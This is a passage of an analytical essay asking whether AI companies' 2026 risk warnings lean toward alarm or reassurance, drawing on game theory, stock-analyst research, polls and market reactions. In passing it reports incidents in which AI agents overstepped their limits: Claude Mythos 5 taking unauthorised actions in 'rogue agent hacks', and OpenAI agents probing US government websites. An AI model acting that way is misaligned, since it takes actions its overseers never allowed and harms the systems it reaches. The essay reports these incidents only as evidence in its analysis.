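David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, explains that Sacks is accusing Anthropic of using fear to win strict rules that it can easily follow but start-ups and open-source projects cannot. In December VandeHei and Allen quoted Sacks's more specific complaint that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can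 absorb but businesses that build many small custom models cannot.

The arithmetic behind this is sound. Suppose complying with a safety law costs $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, so compliance would take about 0.15 per cent of it. A start-up with revenue of $500 million would spend 20 per cent.

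Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a threshold, and others apply only to the most advanced models. This answers much of the objection, but an exempt start-up would still face the whole burden once it crossed the threshold, which is about when it would begin to worry the leading companies.

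Some of Amodei's other requests don't fit the charge well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that US states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation to protect itself would normally want a single set of national rules and some protection in court. But a proposal puts no burden on its author until a legislature passes it, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there was no new law.

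A developer can have a selfish reason to ask for a law that the facts justify, so even a correct charge of regulatory capture would be weak evidence about the danger itself. Kahn compares AI companies with restaurants. Large chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

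### Scott Alexander's defence

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that these explanations are clearly false because experts outside the companies are just as worried, the leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and the supposed plot would be very stupid.

Alexander cites outside opinion from a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10 per cent or higher, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, now both campaign about AI risk.

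In the earlier game with two statements and even odds, at a lean of 0.1, hearing "high danger" raises the chance that the developer leans toward alarm from 50 to 60 per cent. If independent experts then establish that the danger is above 0.6, the chance returns to 50 per cent, because either kind of developer would have given the warning. Outside agreement therefore removes the suspicion that the warning created, but leaves any suspicion the public had before.

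A survey of opinion doesn't establish the danger, and the experts disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is not worried, although Alexander points out that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. The people who resigned are more persuasive than the survey because they gave up or risked money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise in writing not to criticise the company. His refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September drew wide attention, probably gave up millions.

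Alexander's evidence on the leaders' history is strongest for Amodei. In 2013, before he worked in the technology industry, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said he feared an arms race between companies and hoped they could be made to cooperate, so he did not invent the worry or the remedy for a share sale.

This is evidence of Amodei's beliefs, but the lean is the company's and depends on what the company gains now. A sincere person may run a business that profits when he repeats what he has always believed, and the profit can affect how often and how loudly he repeats it. The Next Web describes how closely Anthropic's call for a slowdown coincided with its commercial activity in June 2026. Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares on the 1st, called for a coordinated slowdown on the 5th, and on the 9th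 released Claude Fable 5, which came top in every major benchmark.

Not all the leaders share Amodei's history. Alexander retells a former adviser's account of proposing in 2017 that OpenAI try to prevent an arms race. The adviser remembers Brockman, now OpenAI's president, repeatedly asking how the company could raise more money and win. This is one person's memory of an old dispute, but Brockman's name was on OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits, so assuming the whole industry has Amodei's record is risky.

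There is good evidence that the warnings have hurt AI developers, which supports Alexander's third argument. The investor Gavin Baker blames Amodei for adding to the public hostility that now obstructs new data centres. Amodei attributes that hostility to a lack of trust in the industry. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) describes AI leaders as a growing political liability in Washington, and Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax. If the companies hoped to frighten the government into passing laws that favoured them, they had achieved little by December.

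However, people do carry out bad plans, and the companies may have expected a warmer reception. They also got a voluntary accord, signed at the White House on 29 September, under which they would police themselves. It needed no law and is close to what the Associated Press's experts thought the companies wanted.

### The case for a lean toward reassurance

AI developers earn most of their money by releasing models, and a frightened regulator can stop a release. In August, Anthropic was bringing in revenue at more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025, so even a short delay to a popular product would be costly. Baker, an investor, wanted Amodei to present a more positive picture of AI, and other investors have the same interest in keeping people calm about it.

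The warnings also contain much reassurance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to take this position. Anthropic's strategy is to build advanced AI carefully and so push its rivals to be careful, which makes sense only if a careful company can make AI safe enough.

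In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) also thinks that Amodei understates the problem. The group believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States could not slow down for that long without an agreement with China. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project are both known for taking AI risk very seriously, so they are not neutral judges. Still, some critics call Amodei an alarmist and others call him complacent, so he does not obviously lean either way.

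Employees of AI companies may be more worried than the companies say they are. According to VandeHei and Allen, many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that the most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones. The most worried employees may be the most willing to talk to journalists, so this account may overstate how common their view is. But employees see the evidence first, and if the view is common inside the companies, the public statements are too mild.

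This is one reason access for outside evaluators matters. An evaluator who works alongside a company's staff can hear their doubts and compare them with what the company publishes. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators in this way.

Both companies have also kept releasing models that they consider dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, reported early evidence that a model called Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold on the company's own scale of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Anthropic released Fable 5 four days after calling for a slowdown, with safeguards that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Earlier in the year, Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reported that Anthropic had given up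 a promise to delay risky models if its competitors did not.

These releases are weaker evidence than they appear, because competition can lead both honest developers and those that play down the danger to release models. A developer that wanted the public to know the exact danger might still release its models if it believed that stopping alone would give the lead to a less careful rival. A commenter on the forum LessWrong describes Anthropic's position roughly as wanting everyone to slow down, itself included, but refusing to stop alone.

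Positions on legislation separate the two better. A 2025 proposal would have barred US states from regulating AI without creating a federal law to replace state rules. A company that wanted few restrictions had good reason to support it or keep quiet, but Amodei publicly opposed it.

### What the pauses cost

A company loses something by pausing training, but not by merely issuing a warning. Let c be what the company loses by pausing, g what it gains if the pause makes the public believe its warning, and a the accident losses that the pause prevents if the danger is real. A company that thinks its model is safe expects to gain g − c by pausing, while one that thinks its model is dangerous expects to gain g + a − c. If c is between g and g + a, only the second company will pause, so the pause shows that the company believes its warning, which the warning alone could not show.

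OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work twice in 2026:

| Company and period | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | Why the cost may be lower than it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Parts of its training | Two weeks, and longer for some of the largest runs | It had to repair its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | It had to respond to two incidents of its own |
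| OpenAI, September to October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | About eleven days | It was short of computing power |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Its other research continued |

Anthropic paused some training in the summer after its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI paused training in September after reports that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as promising to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety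 checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the company's November proposal, reports that OpenAI said the pause carried a competitive cost, but gives no amount.

Anthropic's delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, doesn't interrupt sales of its existing models, which bring in about $1.25 billion a week, or $65 billion a year. But if the next model would have raised revenue by a tenth, releasing it six weeks late would cost roughly $750 million.

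The possible gain is larger than this cost. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. If the delay made the company look careful enough to raise its value by 0.1 per cent, its shareholders would gain about $965 million. In the notation above, g would then be larger than c, and even a company that thought its model was perfectly safe would be willing to delay. How investors would respond is a separate question, but a six-week delay before a share sale of this size cannot by itself prove that the company believes what it says.

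The delay also helps the public less than its length suggests. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic has also made a smaller-sounding commitment to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses a new model to improve the next one. If it did this throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects that AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all office work about four weeks later.

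Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a pause in training is a sacrifice or ordinary scheduling. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. OpenAI's case is similarly hard to judge, because a company short of computing power can pause training and use the spare capacity to serve paying customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand for Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier.

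Even if a pause is a real sacrifice, it is hard to interpret, because it signals both that the company has found a danger and that it stops when it finds one. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), Altman said that the shift toward safety would have a cost, but one worth bearing to maintain confidence that US companies develop AI responsibly. A developer that leans toward reassurance could pause for the same reason. After an embarrassing incident, a short pause may be the smallest sacrifice that would protect all later releases. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as damage control, since Amodei says that no incident prompted it.

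### What investors, customers and regulators hear

Unlike the developer in the basic game, real companies speak to several audiences. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive was warning about catastrophe. The two statements are compatible, because a technology can be both lucrative and dangerous. But they suggest that a company cares about how powerful its technology seems and how hard the danger seems to manage. It would like the technology to seem very powerful. It would probably like the danger to seem hard enough to manage that everybody needs rules, but not so hard that a careful company would have to stop selling.

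This matches what the companies published in November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI and also asked for limits on how capable it becomes. Investors, customers and legislators can all read such a document, so the game's assumption that every audience gets the same statement is reasonable for public essays, but much less so for private meetings with investors or officials.

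Companies also face legal consequences for what they write in share-offering documents, because US investors can sue over false statements and important omissions. A company may be sued if it leaves out a serious risk that later comes true, but it rarely suffers for describing one that doesn't, so its lawyers have reason to list every danger they can think of. An alarming passage in these documents is therefore weak evidence of which way a company leans, while a reassuring passage deserves more weight than it would in an essay.

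System cards, the reports on safety tests that developers publish with new models, come closer to the checkable evidence discussed earlier. Outsiders can verify only the tests they can repeat, and the developer chooses which tests to run. But reporting some results has drawbacks for the developer. When OpenAI announced that Astra might be a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, it cited that possibility as one of its reasons for imposing stricter controls on its own training. A developer that wanted the public's estimate of the danger to be as low as possible would not have made the announcement.

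In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn describes this as a temporary restriction on foreign users. Researchers at Fudan University use the episode to examine the gap between AI companies' safety claims and their concrete interests. Someone who only wanted to raise alarm would have counted the order as a success, since the government had become frightened enough to act, but it was a loss for a company that makes its money by selling access to its models.

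### Which lean the record suggests

The evidence fits a limited lean much better than a one-way lean. A company trying to cause as much fear as possible would not tell the public that the risks can be made very small, and a company trying to minimize fear would not ask for the government to have the power to block its training. The warnings have also changed with events, which a developer with a one-way lean would have had no reason to wait for. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for the extra time to be useful, and he names the two developments in 2026 that changed his mind.

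A lean toward the middle is harder to rule out. A company that wanted the same moderate rules whatever the danger would ask for regulation year after year but never for a halt, as Anthropic has. Anthropic's requests have grown stronger as its models have improved, which is evidence against such a lean. But if it does lean this way, its calls for moderate rules would not tell the public whether the danger is moderate or extreme.

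The direction of the lean seems to depend on the subject. When a company describes future systems or the industry as a whole, most of the suspected motives point toward alarm. When it describes its own released products, it has reason to reassure, because sales and the freedom to release more models depend on those products being seen as safe. For general warnings about advanced AI, a reasonable range for the probability that the company leans toward alarm is 40 to 75 per cent. For its assessment of a model it is selling, 10 to 40 per cent seems more plausible. These ranges are judgements about incentives, and they assume that the company leans one way or the other. Allowing for the possibility that it has no lean would bring the average lean closer to zero.

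If a company leans by 0.1 in one direction or the other, the average lean behind a general warning is between 0.02 toward reassurance and 0.05 toward alarm. In the middle of the scale, the public should then set its estimate between 0.05 below and slightly above the one the company wants. For a company's account of its own product, the public should set its estimate 0.02 to 0.08 above the one the company wants. The public's loss in the most informative equilibrium would be between 0.0087 and 0.0197 for general warnings and between 0.0131 and 0.0262 for product assessments. The public learns less from product assessments because it has a better idea of which way the company leans.

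How far the companies' warnings lean is much less certain than these figures imply, and their statements don't measure it directly. Lobbying records and political donations could reduce this uncertainty fastest. If a company publicly asks for rules but pays to defeat them elsewhere, its spending shows which outcome it prefers.

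## How investors and the public discount interested speakers

People who suspect a speaker of leaning one way should discount whatever helps that side and believe whatever hurts it. The best evidence on how far listeners do this comes from investors' responses to stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings and advise investors on what to buy. Many analysts work for banks that want business from the companies they write about, so investors have reason to suspect them of optimism.

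### Good news from optimists

Blanes i Vidal tested the prediction that investors give a forecast less weight the more favourable it is. The data cover 1,178,425 forecasts of quarterly earnings that 7,274 analysts made between 1993 and 2001. The test compares each forecast with the consensus just before it, then looks at what the company earned and how its share price moved that day relative to the market. Analysts count as more suspect the more often they have forecast too high for the same company.

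Take a company with a share price of $40 and expected earnings of 40 cents a share.

| Forecast compared with the consensus | Analyst | Actual earnings compared with the consensus, on average | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents below | Average | 13.6 cents below | −0.7% |
| 10 cents above | Average | 1.3 cents above | +0.15% |
| 10 cents above | Least optimistic fifth | 6.8 cents above | +0.27% |
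| 10 cents above | Most optimistic fifth | 2 cents below | +0.02% |

Investors reacted almost five times as strongly to bad news as to good news. This was reasonable because, compared with a forecast that matched the consensus, the pessimistic forecast lowered expected earnings by about 13 cents, while the optimistic one raised them by only 2 cents.

An analyst's record affected how investors reacted to good news, but they marked a company down by about the same amount whoever made a pessimistic forecast. This fits Morgan and Stocken's argument that unfavourable news is credible because a biased analyst would not want to give it. It does not fit the simpler explanation that every analyst is sincerely too optimistic by the same amount, because investors would then subtract a constant, and good and bad news would move prices equally. Morgan and Stocken's model does not explain, however, why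 earnings fell further below the consensus than pessimistic analysts forecast.

Blanes i Vidal also found more bias among analysts at small brokerages, and in forecasts for large companies that many analysts follow. A preliminary explanation is that these analysts have little bargaining power over the managers they depend on. A small evaluator that needs access to a leading AI developer would be in much the same position.

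Biased analysts may distort only some of their recommendations. Wang (2009), in *Reputation acquisition of underwriter analysts*, compared analysts whose banks had led a company's share offering with other analysts. The first group's recommendations performed worse only in the top category, "Strong Buy". Wang's explanation is that an analyst who is going to risk their reputation on a false recommendation might as well make the most profitable one. The analyst therefore raises a weak company straight to the highest rating and rates most others honestly.

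An alarmist AI developer that cared about its reputation might likewise describe most of its models accurately but occasionally give a fairly harmless one its most severe warning. Its moderate warnings would then deserve more trust than its extreme ones. Wang found that the biased "Strong Buy" ratings performed worst when analysts' forecasts for a company varied most. This is discouraging for AI warnings, since experts disagree so much about AI's dangers.

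### Investors who take advice literally

The average reaction to analysts' stock ratings combines very different responses from large and small investors. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, used the size of trades on the New York Stock Exchange to separate institutions from individuals. Large traders bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold", so they treated each rating as less favorable than its name. Small traders bought after both "strong buy" and "buy", and did nothing after "hold".

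Large traders discounted ratings more heavily when the analyst's bank had a stake in the company's share offering. According to the working paper by Malmendier and Shanthikumar, small traders made no such distinction and lost money as a result. They may have been naive, or may have found it too much trouble to look up which bank had sold which shares.

De Franco, Lu and Vasvari (2007), in *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts’ Misleading Behavior*, examined 50 cases in which a legal settlement later showed that analysts had published views they did not hold. While the misleading advice was current, most small trades were purchases and most large trades were sales.

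A speaker may also tell two audiences different things, and outsiders can compare the messages to detect the speaker's motives. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014) reasoned that a sincerely optimistic analyst would issue both glowing recommendations and high earnings forecasts, while one who mainly wanted to attract small investors would pair glowing recommendations with more modest forecasts. They found that the second pattern was common, and more common among analysts with stronger conflicts of interest.

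The same comparison could work for AI developers. A company that sincerely fears its models should sound worried to investors and in internal planning documents as well as to legislators. Private conversations may also be more informative than public ones. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) cites research showing that analysts give fund managers useful information through social networks but make overly optimistic recommendations in public.

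### When part of the public believes everything

Credulous listeners change what a speaker says to everybody. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, add to Crawford and Sobel's game some listeners who take every report literally. The speaker cannot tell them apart from the sceptics. Suppose everyone except the credulous knows that a developer leans toward alarm by b, and let α be the credulous share of the public. Over most of the scale, the developer then reports a danger of

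θ + b/α.

Sceptics know this rule, so they subtract b/α and learn the exact danger. By exaggerating slightly more, the developer could move their estimate closer to the one it wants, θ + b. But the credulous already believe θ + b/α, which is higher than θ + b, and a stronger report would raise their estimate further. When the exaggeration reaches b/α, the developer's loss from this exactly offsets its gain from the sceptics.

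The developer cannot report a danger above 1, so it has to use a broad category near the top of the scale. If b is 0.1 and half the public is credulous, it overstates the danger by 0.2 for models with a danger of up to 0.76 and gives every model above that the maximum rating. The table shows the simplest equilibrium, which has one broad category at the top.

| Credulous share of the public | Exaggeration | Models whose danger sceptics learn exactly | Sceptics' loss | Credulous listeners' loss | Average loss |
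|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two statements only | None | 0.0308 | – | 0.0308 |
| One third | 0.3 | 0 to 0.67 | 0.0029 | 0.0722 | 0.0260 |
| One half | 0.2 | 0 to 0.76 | 0.0012 | 0.0350 | 0.0181 |
| All | 0.1 | – | – | 0.0093 | 0.0093 |

Teaching some people to be sceptical can do harm, because the developer then exaggerates more. If the credulous share falls from a half to a third, the newly sceptical gain a lot, but the loss of those who remain credulous doubles and the average loss rises. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that regulating what speakers may say, or reducing their bias, is safer than warning the audience. They also note that their model fits the overcommunication in Cai and Wang's experiment.

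All this depends on the developer's lean being limited. A developer that always wanted more alarm would want to frighten credulous people as much as possible, so nothing would restrain its warnings.

The audience's credulity also matters much less when the developer is as likely to want to alarm people as to reassure them, because even sceptics then take its request at face value, except near the ends of the scale.

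### What suspicion in both directions would look like

Investors worry that analysts are too optimistic and hardly ever that they are too gloomy, so the research on analysts covers suspicion in only one direction. If listeners thought a speaker might be biased in either direction, they should react less to extreme claims of both kinds. A graph of their estimate against the speaker's claim would flatten at both ends, whereas for analysts it flattens only for good news.

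A narrower steep part, where estimates follow claims, would show that the public suspects a larger lean. If the public thought a lean of 0.1 was equally likely in either direction, its estimates would follow claims almost all the way from 0.1 to 0.9. If it thought half of developers were honest and the rest were split evenly between the two kinds of one-way developer, its estimates would follow claims only between 0.37 and 0.63.

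A company's record should also matter for both good and bad news. People would discount warnings from a developer that had often raised false alarms and believe its reassurance. They would do the opposite with a developer that had often played down real dangers. For analysts, however, the record mattered only for good news.

Blanes i Vidal's test would be hard to repeat on AI developers. The analysts in that test made about eleven forecasts for each company they covered, and investors soon saw the actual earnings each time. AI companies have issued few comparable warnings, and nobody regularly publishes the true level of danger to compare them with.

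### Belief in the danger and belief in the speaker

American opinion polls in autumn 2026 show that many people feared AI but had little trust in those warning about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In the same poll, 74 per cent trusted the leaders of AI companies "not so much" or not at all, and 3 per cent trusted them a lot.

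At least 47 per cent of Americans must have both worried about human survival and had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders, so people can fear AI without trusting the companies that make it.

Distrust can even make a warning more believable. If people think AI companies want to reassure them, they should take a severe warning seriously, just as investors believed bad news from optimistic analysts. But the poll cannot show that respondents reasoned this way, because they had also heard about the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation, and they may distrust the companies over jobs or political power rather than honesty.

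A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September asked more directly about the companies' sincerity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 26 per cent thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. Landymore's conclusion that the public is largely "buying" the warnings goes too far, because people can reject the idea of a marketing stunt and still think that the companies exaggerate, want favourable rules or don't know what they are talking about.

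In the Politico poll, 63 per cent saw at least a "moderate risk" that AI would lead to human extinction. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) reports that this includes 20 per cent who saw a "significant risk" and 17 per cent who thought extinction "almost certain", which leaves 26 per cent at "moderate". The 17 per cent are far more pessimistic than most of the companies' own warnings, so they probably did not get their estimate by taking those warnings literally.

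People can also support the companies' requests without trusting the companies. Someone who thinks a company is hiding how dangerous its models are has as much reason to want outside standards as someone who believes everything it publishes. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (8 October 2026), found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow".

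It is also hard to tell from the polls whether the warnings changed anybody's mind. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, before the summer's incidents and the September warnings. But fear of extinction could have risen without changing this figure, because the question was about daily life.

None of these published results shows how many people think the companies play the danger down. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether companies exaggerate the danger, understate it or describe it accurately, once for future AI in general and once for the products they sell. They should also ask how sure people are, because an even split between "exaggerate" and "understate" could mean either that everybody is unsure or that there are two camps, each certain of its answer.

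Suppose a developer with a lean of 0.1 asks for an estimate of 0.5. A public unsure of the direction of the lean would adopt 0.5, while the two camps would settle on 0.4 and 0.6. Regulators who followed the average would act the same way in both cases, but the two camps would keep arguing, even though both had heard the statement correctly.

A survey experiment could measure how much people discount a warning because of its source. Researchers would show the same warning to randomly chosen groups, attributing it to a developer in one group, a rival in another and a university scientist in a third, and then compare the groups' estimates of the danger.

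### Share prices after the warnings

Investors put money behind their judgements, so their reactions might seem better evidence than polls. Amodei's call for a slowdown appeared on Saturday, 12 September, and Altman and Elon Musk soon backed it. On Monday the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 1 per cent, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia closed down 3.3 per cent and its rival AMD 4 per cent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

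However, shares in some of the biggest AI developers rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Alphabet was up almost 2 per cent that morning, Microsoft 1.6 per cent and Meta about 1.4 per cent. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in the article, said that if progress slowed, these companies could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already had. Chipmakers would then lose orders.

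This split suggests that investors were thinking more about spending than about danger. A chipmaker loses sales when the companies slow down, whether they do so because AI is dangerous or to save money. Luria also doubted that a slowdown was under way, since no company had announced a halt to training. Investors had other worries that Monday too. Oil was above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5 per cent, and markets expected interest rates to rise.

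Even without the other news, we could not tell from the size of the fall how much investors believed. Nvidia's 3.3 per cent fall could reflect an 11-percentage-point rise in the probability of a slowdown that would destroy 30 per cent of its value, or a 33-point rise in the probability of one that would destroy 10 per cent. Share prices are an even worse guide to the risk of extinction, because investors who expect it have little use for the money they would save by selling.

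The companies that issued the strongest warnings had no publicly traded shares at the time. The nearest substitute was SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors. Its shares fell 10 per cent in Tokyo, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese report of figures from CNBC. If investors had taken the warnings as an advertisement for OpenAI's technology, SoftBank should have risen. The fall is some evidence against the sales-pitch theory, at least for investors, but AI shares fell across Asia that day and SoftBank may partly have fallen with them.

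Several warnings also came too close together to separate their effects. Coxon's resignation, an Anthropic researcher's statement that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 per cent, and Amodei's essay all appeared within about a week. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which studies how share prices respond to news about what AI agents can do, had a smaller version of the same problem and leaves out one day of media coverage to avoid counting the same news twice.

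Older data also suggest that investors respond to AI policy more than to AI danger. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of risk and tested whether shares more exposed to each type of news earned higher returns. Only news that the method classed as misinformation had a reliable effect, a difference in returns of about half a per cent a month between the most and least exposed shares. Peaks in this news mostly reflected political events such as the EU AI Act and US executive orders. The method found too little distinct news about AI safety failures to test its effect separately, and the data end before the 2026 warnings.

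An earlier announcement gives somewhat clearer evidence that investors believe what a developer says about its model. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported that software and cybersecurity shares dropped after Anthropic disclosed how good Claude Mythos Preview was at finding software vulnerabilities. Investors had little reason to sell those shares unless they thought the model could do much of what Anthropic described. But they could believe in the model's abilities and still think Anthropic had the danger well under control.
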